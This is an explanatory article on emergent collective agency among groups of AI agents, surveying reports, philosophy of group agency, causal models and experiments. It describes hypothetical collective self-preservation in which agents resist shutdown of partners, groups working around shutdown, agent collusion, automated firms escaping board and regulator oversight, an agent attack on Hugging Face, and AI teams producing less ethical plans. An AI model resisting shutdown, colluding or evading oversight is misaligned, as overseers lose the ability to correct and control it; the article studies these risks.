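# Emergent Collective Agency in Groups of AI Agents

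## What does the 2025 report claim?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to complete a task. Most of today's agents run on a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how such an agent works in a loop. The agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome, and then plans again.

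A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that interact and adjust to one another. A company may set one up on purpose, for example with one agent that writes software and another that checks it. One can also arise without a designer, when agents working for different people meet in a market or on a website. Single-agent evaluation tests one AI system by itself for dangerous abilities or tendencies.

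In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long study of what can go wrong when agents interact. It has 44 authors, who come from universities, research institutes and AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They state at the outset that authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim.

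The report sorts failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents that share a goal get in one another's way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Seven risk factors can lead to such failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and weaknesses in multi-agent security. Emergent agency (section 3.6) is the possibility that the group itself comes to act like an agent, with capabilities or goals that none of its members has. The other six factors concern what happens between agents.

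### What counts as emergent

Hammond and colleagues call a behaviour emergent if a complex entity with many interacting parts exhibits it but no part does "when viewed individually". One of their examples from nature is ant colonies building bridges.

A sum of individual agents' actions does not count as emergence. If ten agents send a hundred messages each, the group's thousand messages are only a total. A new behaviour that one agent develops because of the others does not count either. Individual agents trained together in simulated worlds have picked up tool use, new ways of moving, or communication, but Hammond and colleagues class these results under selection pressures because the behaviour belongs to the individual. Machine-learning researchers also often call an ability "emergent" when large models have it and smaller ones lack it, but section 3.6 is about the number of agents rather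 than the size of one model.

This definition doesn't require the behaviour to be surprising or unplanned. A group that people put together on purpose can meet it as easily as one that formed by accident.

The report divides emergent agency into emergent capabilities and emergent goals, and illustrates both with a termite mound. One termite cannot build a mound, but the colony can, so mound-building is an emergent capability. It would also be strange to say that any one termite has the goal of a finished mound, but we can predict the colony's behaviour well by treating the colony as having that goal. The report follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that this is enough for the colony to have the goal. A group's goals and capabilities can vary independently. When a group has both, the report calls this higher-level agency or collective intelligence.

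### The examples

The example closest to existing technology comes from chemistry. Separate narrow systems can plan research, predict the properties of molecules and help to make new ones. If someone joined them into an automated loop of testing and revision, the authors argue, the whole could design dangerous compounds far beyond the ability of any single system. They cite published work on such tools but present the dangerous workflow only as a possibility. Its capability would meet the definition, much as actor-critic learning does, in which a short-sighted component that acts and a passive one that judges its actions can together plan far ahead. The workflow would also be deliberately assembled, like a clock. People would choose the tools, connect them and decide what to make, so the goal would be theirs.

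The same idea could apply on a larger scale to AI research. As agents automate more of it, a group of them might improve AI systems that in turn do better research, even though no single agent could run the whole cycle. The 2025 report presents this as more speculative. The cycle would count as emergent only if each agent could do just part of the work. If one agent could already do all of it, running a thousand copies would only make it faster, which is accumulation. Here too, people would probably assemble the group, since AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research.

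The 2025 report's main example of an emergent goal is a hypothetical large social network that runs many moderation bots. Each bot has a modest job, such as raising engagement or filtering out content that users dislike. Together they could "subtly but systematically" shift the political views of the whole user population, though nobody programmed any bot to do so.

Of the report's examples, this is the one in which the group's supposed aim owes least to a designer, but it is weak as it stands. The shift in opinion could be a side effect rather than a goal. Stronger evidence that the bots pursue a political outcome as a group would be that they correct course, for instance by pushing harder when users drift back. The report describes no such behavior. If each bot tilts opinion a little in the same direction, the total shift is again an accumulation of individual effects.

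Self-preservation is the most interesting of the four. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents might come to rely on one another so heavily that the group acts to preserve itself so it can finish its tasks, although no single agent would. They do not explain how, but it could happen if agent A needs the output of agent B, B needs C's, and C needs A's. Each agent would keep its supplier running so that its own task doesn't fail. Anyone who tried to switch off one of the three would then meet resistance from another, even though no agent protects itself. This case is also hypothetical, but it would fit the definition of an emergent goal better than the moderation bots do, and nobody would have had to design it.

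The report calls discussion of such phenomena among advanced agents "quite speculative", and a footnote acknowledges that this is the only section on a risk without its own case study. The report does recognise emergent capabilities and goals in simple machines. In 2014, Justin Werfel and colleagues described a swarm of small robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures with no central control. An overview table also marks emergent agency as a factor in a case from the section on collusion, about pricing algorithms in the German petrol market. But the report gives no known case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those that run on language models, and none that poses an obvious risk. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 are a candidate for such a case.

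The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the announcement of 19 February 2025, is similarly cautious and acknowledges that most of the dynamics in question had not yet emerged. It still takes the possibility seriously because AI agents can share information, copy themselves and update their behaviour more easily than termites or people can, which could make it easier for a collection of agents to become a collective agent.

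### Why a pass for each member may not be a pass for the group

In section 4.1, Hammond and colleagues conclude that evaluations must take the presence of other agents into account. This conclusion does not depend on the more speculative examples. It starts from an earlier research finding that models that pass as safe individually can still do harm in combination. An emergent capability or goal is, by definition, one that no member of a group shows alone. Each member of a group with a dangerous emergent property can therefore pass a single-agent evaluation, which records only what one system does alone, and testers would see the same results as for a harmless group.

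This claim is hard to dispute, partly because it is so limited. The report shows that a group of agents may be unsafe even after every member has passed safety tests individually, but it does not estimate how often that happens. It calls current understanding of how and when such properties emerge "rudimentary at best".

It also makes it hard to choose which groups to test. A developer can test its own agents together in a laboratory, but once deployed, they will meet agents from other companies. Hammond and colleagues note that methods for measuring emergence may need information about those agents that neither outsiders nor rival developers can get.

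Later authors have taken up the argument, sometimes in stronger terms. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that collusion, cascading failures and leaks of information "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". That is too strong, because a test of one agent could well reveal a readiness to collude, even if it could not show what a group of such agents would do. Reid and colleagues are more careful. Their list of failures to guard against includes groups of agents acquiring collective capabilities that no member has and no owner approved.

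*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) extends this idea from dangerous abilities to general intelligence. It proposes, as a hypothesis, that human-level generality might first appear in a group of less capable agents with complementary skills, and suggests that safety work should therefore go beyond evaluating and aligning individual agents. The paper is not fully independent of the 2025 report, because two of its five authors, Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier, also worked on the report.

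For their own part, Hammond and colleagues propose four lines of research:

- experiments with large numbers of capable agents, which are expensive and need simulated settings close enough to the real world to teach anything;
- a theory of emergent capabilities, since existing methods for comparing the parts with the whole need a great deal of computation and have yet to prove their worth;
- a theory of emergent goals, because techniques that look for goals inside one model may not carry over to a group;
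- tools to monitor collective agents and intervene on them.

### Earlier versions of the idea, and an objection

The idea that many limited AI systems might add up to something more predates the 2025 report, and it was partly hopeful at first. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued against picturing advanced AI as one all-purpose agent with its own goals. He expected a growing range of AI services, each with a bounded task, which together could do anything such an agent could do. Because these services would include developing new services, AI could speed up its own improvement across a distributed system, with people setting the goals and no single agent rewriting itself. The 2025 report presents this group-level self-improvement as a danger, whereas Drexler saw it as the safer route.

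Drexler denied that a system of services amounts to a single agent that maximises some quantity, and he held that systems with many agents differ in structure from single agents. But he listed the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" as a subject for further study. The later concern that simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" falls under this open question, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) cites him alongside Hammond and colleagues in support of it. As a summary of Drexler, the citation is one-sided, because he mainly argued the opposite.

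Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described how a group can do harm, without assuming that the group itself is an agent. He focused on processes that tend to play out regardless of which agents carry out the steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. The people at the front may change places with the people at the back, and the group still arrives. Critch observed that it can be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's plan than by persuading that person alone.

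Critch's main story, the Production Web, applies this to an economy. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those without it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, too fast for regulators or their own boards to follow. Each pursues something like maximum production in its industry. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch then retells the story with engineering automated before management, and the outcome is the same because competitive pressure drives both versions. He declined to call such a process an agent, since he thought the label would confuse more than it helped. He preferred to look for the control loop that keeps the process going.

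Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what the people they work for want), objected in the discussion of Critch's post. In his view, the disaster depends on individual AIs being misaligned. If each company's AI served its shareholders well, it would tell the board where things were heading. It might still accumulate resources as fast as competition required, but it would then use them as the shareholders wished, and shareholders need food and air. He also thought that serving shareholders in this way would be only a slight competitive disadvantage. By his estimate, an owner who saves 95 per cent when the average is 99 per cent would still keep about half of their original share after the economy had grown ten-thousandfold.

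Critch replied that the boards themselves would loosen control. Regular check-ins slow a company down, so each board would tell its automated chief executive to skip them, while wishing that the other boards would stop doing the same. He also regarded alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against treating nearly perfect as perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano still considered it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. The two men disagreed partly about what "alignment" means and partly about how strong competitive pressure would be.

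Group failures do not always come from misaligned individuals, as an experiment in the 2025 report shows. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. Neither model had a bad aim, and each rule works where everybody follows it. Together, however, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a programme for research on interacting agents, also makes the general point that individually aligned agents can take part in harmful collective dynamics. The driving experiment shows miscoordination and does not support emergent agency, since the two models did not acquire a shared goal by blocking the road.

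Another reason Christiano's objection doesn't apply to emergent capabilities is that the tools in the chemistry example need no goals, good or bad. The objection also doesn't show that testing agents individually is enough. Even if he is right that a fault in one agent explains some disaster, that fault may appear only when the agent is with others. An agent that protects its partners from being switched off, for example, will look harmless when tested alone. The remedy might then be to fix the individual agent, but testers would have to watch the group to learn what needed fixing.

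His objection still largely holds against the claim about emergent goals. The moderation bots and the Production Web could both have a simpler explanation, that either some members already had the harmful aim or none did and the harm was a side effect.

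## When does a group count as an agent with its own goals?

To tell an emergent goal from a side effect, we need a rule for when a group has a goal. Hammond and colleagues follow Dennett, who ascribes a goal to a system when doing so helps predict what the system will do. Dennett introduced this way of predicting in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and called it the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess program can, without knowing its code, work out the best move for an opponent that wants to win and expect the program to make it.

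For most objects, the intentional stance doesn't help us predict what they will do. Physics is a better guide to the behavior of a volcano, for example. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of a lectern. We could say that it wants to stay where it is, but we would have predicted that it would stay there anyway. According to *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog post critical of Dennett, his argument is that attributing purposes to the lectern doesn't improve our predictions.

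### Stricter conditions

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for agency, which List (2021) gives in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. An agent must have states that represent its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three.

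In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, List applied the conditions to a crowd flowing through a public space. The crowd may have emergent properties, such as lanes of people walking the same way, but he does not count it as an agent. A corporation can be an agent because its accounts and market reports represent its situation, its board adopts targets, and its staff act on both. According to List, even deep conflict inside an organisation does not count against its agency, as long as we still need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does.

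Cooperation alone doesn't make a group an agent, however. When workers strike together, List attributes the agency to the individual workers, even if they share an intention and bring about a joint effect. The same would apply to AI agents that merely help one another.

List also disagrees with Dennett about what a successful prediction shows. For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" has beliefs and goals, and there is no further question about whether it really has them. List regards predictability as good evidence that a system meets the three conditions, but he thinks meeting them is what makes it an agent. A termite colony easily passes Dennett's test, but whether it meets List's conditions depends on whether anything in the colony represents the mound.

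List's work also helps explain how a group can hold an attitude that none of its members holds. Suppose three agents must decide whether to release a piece of software, and should do so only if it is fast, safe and cheap to run. One agent doubts only the speed, another only the safety, and the third only the cost, so each would refuse if deciding alone. But if they vote on each question separately, every answer is yes by two to one, and the group releases the software. An examiner who had interviewed each agent about the release would have predicted the wrong outcome.

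### Comparing two models of the same group

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond, makes Dennett's rule mathematically precise. Hammond also led the 2025 report, which had recommended this line of research. The method tests whether a simple model with one agent can stand in for a detailed model of the whole group:

1. Build a detailed causal model of the members. It records what each can observe and do, what follows from their actions, and how each member's policy (its rule for choosing actions) would respond to changes elsewhere.
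2. Build a simpler model in which a single agent chooses the policy that does best by one utility function, which gives every outcome a score.
3. Write a translation between the two models, covering both outcomes and changes. A tax on one member in the detailed model might become a slightly different preference for the single agent.
4. Make a change in the detailed model and translate the result. Then translate the change itself and run the simple model. Both routes must give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

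Let *y* be a change, *ω* the translation of changes and *τ* the translation of outcomes. Then P(*τ*(outcome) after *y*) in the detailed model must equal P(outcome after *ω*(*y*)) in the simple one, both for every change that *ω* covers and when nothing changes.

The changes matter because, as with the moderation bots, a goal and a side effect can look identical until someone interferes.

A utility function that never varies raises the lectern problem again for this account. Suppose we assign a rock a score of 7 whatever happens. Everything it could do is then equally good, so whatever it does is a best choice, and the rock is an agent by the basic definition. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that describing the rock this way yields no false predictions, but no informative ones either.

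They respond by defining a "non-trivial" agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of everything else. This excludes the rock but, on its own, little else. A group whose policy changed in some pointless way would still qualify if we assigned it a constant utility of 7. The condition is useful only together with a utility function that makes predictions, such as one that increases with reward.

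### A worked example

The paper's main example is actor-critic learning, which the 2025 report also mentions. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only objective is accuracy. The actor picks the action with the highest prediction, so neither part maximises reward on its own.

Imagine two buttons, with invented numbers. The left button pays 2 and the right one pays 5. Then someone swaps the payments.

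| | Real reward (left, right) | Critic's prediction (left, right) | Actor presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 2, 5 | 2, 5 | right |
| Just after the swap | 5, 2 | 2, 5 | right |
| After the critic relearns | 5, 2 | 5, 2 | left |

Just after the swap, the actor still presses the right button because the critic's predictions have not changed. The actor gets a reward of 2, but the critic had predicted 5. The critic learns from this error, and once it has been trained on results from both buttons, its predictions match the new rewards. The actor then switches to the left button.

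A model that treats the actor and critic as one reward-maximising agent predicts both settled choices, right before the swap and left after the relearning. The pair pursues reward, but neither part does so alone. The critic does equally well by its own standard whether it correctly predicts a reward of 2 or of 5. If an engineer fixed the critic's prediction for the right button at 10, the actor would keep pressing that button for a reward of 2.

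According to a standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram, neither part of the program has an incentive to influence the state of the world, although the program as a whole seems to have one. Viewing the two parts as a single agent resolves this discrepancy. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested this alternative view in 2023, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* proves that it is valid for a program that makes a single decision.

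The proof describes behaviour after both parts have adjusted, so it does not cover the middle row of the table. The one-agent model also has no critic, so it cannot predict the effect of tampering with the critic. Although the goal belongs to neither part, engineers combine an actor with a critic in order to obtain reward.

### Shared goals are not enough

The actor and the critic form one agent even though their aims differ. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* uses another example to show that two agents with the same aim may not form one agent. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. Both receive 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ.

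A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because either of them would lose by switching alone. The detailed model therefore has two stable outcomes while the one-agent model has only one, so the translation fails. It succeeds if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice, because both then choose 1.

Whether a team counts as one agent can depend on how its members reason about one another, as well as on what they want. Jørgensen and colleagues expect this to matter for AI agents in particular, which may interact with copies of themselves or have access to one another's parameters.

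When these two agents do act as one, the group is a collective agent, but its goal is not emergent because each member also has that goal. This is easy to overlook because people usually give a team of AI agents a common task.

### When no collective agent can appear

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent in the simple model if its members' policies never respond to changes elsewhere and the simple model keeps all the information on which the group acts (Proposition 16). The proof also assumes that every possible setting of the simple model corresponds to some setting of the detailed one.

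Any two settings of the group's surroundings in the simple model each correspond to some setting in the detailed model, and the members follow the same policies in both detailed settings. Since the simple model has lost no relevant information, the group must also follow the same policy in both simple settings. A non-trivial agent would have to change its policy between some settings, so the group is not one.

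The assumption about information prevents a false alarm. Suppose the members press a button when a light is red and do nothing when it is blue, but the simple model records only that a light is on. If red lights become more common, the members will press the button more often, and the group will seem to have changed its policy although no member has.

A fixed policy can still produce different actions, just as a driver who always stops at red lights drives through green ones. This makes the result hard to apply to language models, because an agent whose model is no longer being trained may still read about a change and act differently. A researcher could treat that as a new policy or as the old policy with a new observation, depending on how they draw the causal model.

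The proposition also doesn't show that members who respond to changes form a collective agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* presents it as a first example of a theorem about when collective agency emerges, and leaves a fuller theory to future work.

### Countries as agents

The same paper tests the approach in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefits from some pollution at home but suffers from total world pollution, and each country sets its own pollution level by a vote. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences. A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences.

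They compared three ways of voting. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty the best strategy, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit to them. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under a random dictator, one citizen picked by chance decides for the country. The baseline prediction was that pollution would stay as it was before the change.

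| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

On this approach, collective agency is a matter of degree. The more our predictions improve when we treat a group as an agent, the more reason we have to call it one. A country with a stable way of combining its citizens' wishes therefore counts as more of an agent than a country run by whoever wins a lottery, which fits ordinary intuition.

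The percentages do not measure agency directly, though. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, the countries are exact collective agents, because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as a country's utility function. The remaining error comes from estimating the translation.

The result for median voting has a more serious problem. The network received the changes for all 1,000 citizens at once and could give each country whatever preferences fitted best. For any set of pollution levels, some choice of preferences will satisfy the model's equations. A low error could therefore mean only that the citizens' preferences determined the outcome in a way the network could learn. Their preferences did not determine the outcome under a random dictator, because it also depended on a draw that the network was not given. A stricter test would let each country's preferences depend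 only on its own citizens.

The citizens in the simulation were equations, not language-model agents. In an appendix, Jørgensen and colleagues propose using the framework to ask when language-model agents with separate prompts and objectives act like a single agent, and what that agent seems to be pursuing. They suggest combining it with existing measures of goal-directedness in individual models. Another possible use is in debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate fails if the debaters collude, so a proof that they cannot form a collective agent would be valuable. These proposals have not been tested in experiments.

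### Is prediction too cheap a test?

A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room to be at 20 degrees, and we can predict it very well on that basis. If this is enough for having a goal, then goals are everywhere, and finding one in a group of AI agents means little. *The Intentional Stance* adds that Dennett wants to maintain both that a system has beliefs and goals simply because we can successfully treat it as having them, and that there are objective limits on when we may do so. List and Pettit's stricter conditions may not help much, since *Instrumental Robots* remarks on how easy they are to satisfy and considers it likely that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, satisfies them.

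The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offered a partial remedy in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, which asks why we should ever explain an animal's movements by its thoughts, when chemical explanations go deeper and could in theory be more precise. Bennett proposed a unity condition, under which an explanation by goals is justified when it brings together cases that no single mechanism covers. This is a better answer than saying that we often don't know the chemistry. A thermostat doesn't meet the condition, because one mechanism covers everything it does.

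If a single instruction given to every member explains everything a group of AI agents did, attributing a goal to the group adds nothing to the explanation. The case for a group goal is stronger if the members did quite different things, for different immediate reasons, and their actions kept leading to the same result even after someone interfered.

Safety work needs to predict what a group of AI agents will do, which doesn't require settling whether the group has a mind. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett and AI safety, recommends debating how much sense it makes to consider AI systems as agents, rather than whether they will "be agents". *Groups as fictional agents* describes several views on which group agency is only a useful fiction. Pettit accepts this for the bond market and the electorate, but holds that some organised groups are real agents. An operator who wants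 to shut down a group of AI agents can leave that dispute open, because what matters is whether the group will work around the shutdown. If treating the group as an agent predicts this correctly, the operator can rely on it even if the group's agency is a fiction.

This reply is partly convincing, but it relies on the predictions continuing to hold. A group may act as if it had a certain goal in every situation anyone has observed and then behave differently in a new one, and new situations are often the dangerous ones. We can extrapolate with more confidence if we know why the prediction works, for example because the agents keep a shared plan and update it when something goes wrong. Such a plan would represent the group's surroundings and its goals, as List and Pettit require. Even an investigator who accepts Dennett's test can therefore use their conditions to decide what to look for inside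 the group.

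## What have experiments with groups of AI agents found?

Most experimenters ask whether a group outperforms its members, which is easier to measure than whether it has a goal. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, define collective intelligence in these terms. A group has it when

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is the result agent i gets working alone on task x, g is the group's result, and I is the way the agents interact. The group is compared with its best member because it should get no credit just for containing one strong agent.

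A group can outperform every one of its members without being an agent. Suppose three judges each decide 70% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 78.4% of the time. Yet the judges never need to communicate, and nothing in this example has a goal. The improvement is barely an emergent capability either, because a single judge can decide any case the panel can.

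### A society of two million agents

Li and colleagues applied their definition to MoltBook, a social network on which more than two million AI agents post and comment. They planted agents that looked like ordinary users and had them post 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. A language model then judged whether each discussion had reached the right answer.

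The discussions produced correct answers to 0.14% of the questions. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. These two models stood in for MoltBook's best agents, because many agents there run on them.

The society did badly mainly because 98.4% of the posts received no comments. Of the 35 questions that received comments, the society's discussions reached the right answer on three, while GPT-5.2 got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

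Two easier tests help to show whether agents can't do a task or just don't engage with it. In one, the researchers scattered the facts needed for a school maths problem across several comments. Other agents ignored 93 of the 103 problems, but 11 of the 12 attempts at the other 10 were correct. In the second test, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of the 50 threads, 35 got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies continued the count correctly.

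The MoltBook results are good evidence that size alone does not make a group of agents intelligent. We can learn much less from them about agents that have a reason to work together, because MoltBook agents don't have to answer anyone.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Agents in a purpose-built team do respond to one another, but the team usually also does more computing than a single agent would, and this may be the reason if it performs better. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) therefore gave the single agent and the teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while reasoning towards an answer. They tested four models on questions that require several facts in sequence, and compared a single agent with five team designs, including a debate and a chain of agents that each handle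 one step.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent, average accuracy | Best team design, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

The teams won only at the smallest limit, which left almost no room for reasoning. At the largest, the difference nearly disappeared.

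Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the first agent's context, and M the message it passes on. Because the agent produces M from C, M cannot contain more information about Y than C does: I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M). The argument assumes that a single agent makes full use of C, but real models do not. When the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens in the text with random ones, the chain of agents did better than the single agent.

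*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with teams on tasks that required them to act, not just answer text questions. It tested 260 configurations and gave both sides the same tools, prompts and computing. The results depended on how well the form of coordination suited the task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams tend to do better than single agents on work that splits into parallel parts, and worse on work in which each step depends on the last.

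Teams may also fail to make full use of their members' expertise. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams fell short of their expert's performance by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when the agents knew which of them was the expert. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and did so more in larger teams. Compromising also made it harder for a hostile member to mislead the team.

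In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) name large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, by which they mean a system more capable than large human organisations. Tomašev and colleagues had already suggested that even human-level generality might first arise in a group of specialised agents. The experiments count against any version of these forecasts in which adding agents is enough, though they refute neither forecast.

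### A bias that appears in the population

Groups can also differ from their members in what they tend to do. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* using the naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions form. A program repeatedly draws two agents at random from a population of 24, and each agent chooses a letter from a list. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent sees only its own last five rounds, and its prompt describes a game with one partner. Nothing rewards agreement across the population, but with each of the four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama), the population settled on a single letter.

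When the only choices were Q and M, agents with no memory of earlier rounds showed no significant preference, but the populations agreed on one letter significantly more often than the other. The researchers traced how this preference began in Llama 3.1 agents, which chose M 50.8% of the time in their first round, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third.

The cause was an uneven response to past failures. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With M and Q swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time, although the two rates would have been equal for an agent with no preference. As more agents favoured M, the others met it more often in successful rounds, which strengthened the preference.

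This experiment comes closest to showing the kind of group-level tendency that Hammond and colleagues argue single-agent evaluation would miss. A tester who asked one agent for its opening move would find no bias, but could reveal it by giving that agent an invented history of two rounds. In a population, the agents' interactions produce these histories and then reinforce the result. A tester can try every history when there are only two letters and two rounds, but this quickly becomes impossible for agents doing realistic work.

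In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubted that the conventions had emerged at all. They objected that the program makes agents keep the last word that matched, which makes agreement more likely in later rounds. They also described the game to 14 language models. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, so the agents might have been reproducing research from their training data.

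Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that the models they questioned answered as if there were a single opponent. If every pair had kept the first letter it agreed on, different pairs would have kept different letters and the population would not have agreed. Their case is even stronger for the bias, because training data might teach a model that such games end in agreement but is unlikely to teach it that M should beat Q.

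Llama 3.1 populations that started with everyone on the weaker letter drifted to the stronger one without any outside push. This looks a little like correcting course, but only in the way that a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl does. The lopsided response to memory explains the whole drift, so calling the preference for M a group goal would add nothing to the explanation.

### Teams that behave worse than one agent

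*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looked at tendencies that matter more than a harmless bias between two letters. It used 12 tasks in which profit or efficiency conflicts with ethics. In ten of them, a client asks a consultancy for a plan, for instance to raise a regional bank's profits. These ten tasks are based on cases in which American regulators had accused real companies of breaking the law. In the other two, a software team builds a news recommender or a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

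With Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more tasks, which raised their ethics scores, but this accounted for only about 22% of the gap. Human raters who did not know the source of each plan gave the teams' plans an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents' plans 0.72.

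The transcripts suggest that this happened partly because a manager divided up the work. An agent responsible only for financial projections did not consider ethics, while an agent working alone saw the whole plan. Some team members objected, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them.

The effect varies by model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank to 0.045 in the consultancy and 0.007 in the sepsis task, but it remained at about 0.14 for the news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, and GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone. Better training of individual agents can therefore remove much of the problem, as one would expect from Christiano's argument. The harm also looks like a side effect, because people gave these teams their business goals and nothing in the transcripts suggests that a team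 was aiming at an unethical plan.

### Measuring coordination

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured how the agents' actions fit together rather than who performs better. The main quantity is synergy, the information that two sources give jointly and neither gives alone. For example, a lamp might be on exactly when its two switches are in different positions. If each switch is up or down at random, one switch alone gives no information about whether the lamp is on, but the two together determine it, so all of their information about the lamp is synergy. Redundancy is information that either source would give without the other.

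Riedl divides up what two agents' current guesses reveal about their next ones:

I(X₁, X₂; T) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundancy + synergy

X₁ and X₂ are the current guesses, T is the pair of next guesses, and the "unique" terms are the information about T that only one agent's guess provides.

In one experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents played a game in which each guessed a number and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many players there were. If all the agents react in the same way, the total keeps swinging past the target, so they need to react differently from one another.

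Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Synergy appeared with all three prompts, but agents took on more distinct roles with the third. The current guesses of any three agents also typically helped to predict how far off the whole group would be in the next round, which they did not with the other two prompts. This fits Jørgensen and colleagues' point that whether a team acts as one can depend on how its members reason about one another. However, the third prompt did not make groups significantly more successful. Synergy was associated with success only when redundancy was also high, meaning that the agents both complemented one another and were aligned on the target.

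Riedl compared the real groups with scrambled versions of the same data to rule out simpler explanations. Mixing up the agents' identities breaks any stable roles. Shifting each agent's guesses in time preserves its own pattern but breaks its coordination with the others. The tests showed that the agents' separate patterns over time could not account for the synergy, and a further check showed that different learning speeds were not the only source of the roles.

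The evidence is clearer for the whole collection of groups than for any one of them. On one of the main tests, only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, which is no more than chance would produce, but the result became significant when Riedl pooled the groups. Three of the four other models tested showed similar synergy, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to coordinate.

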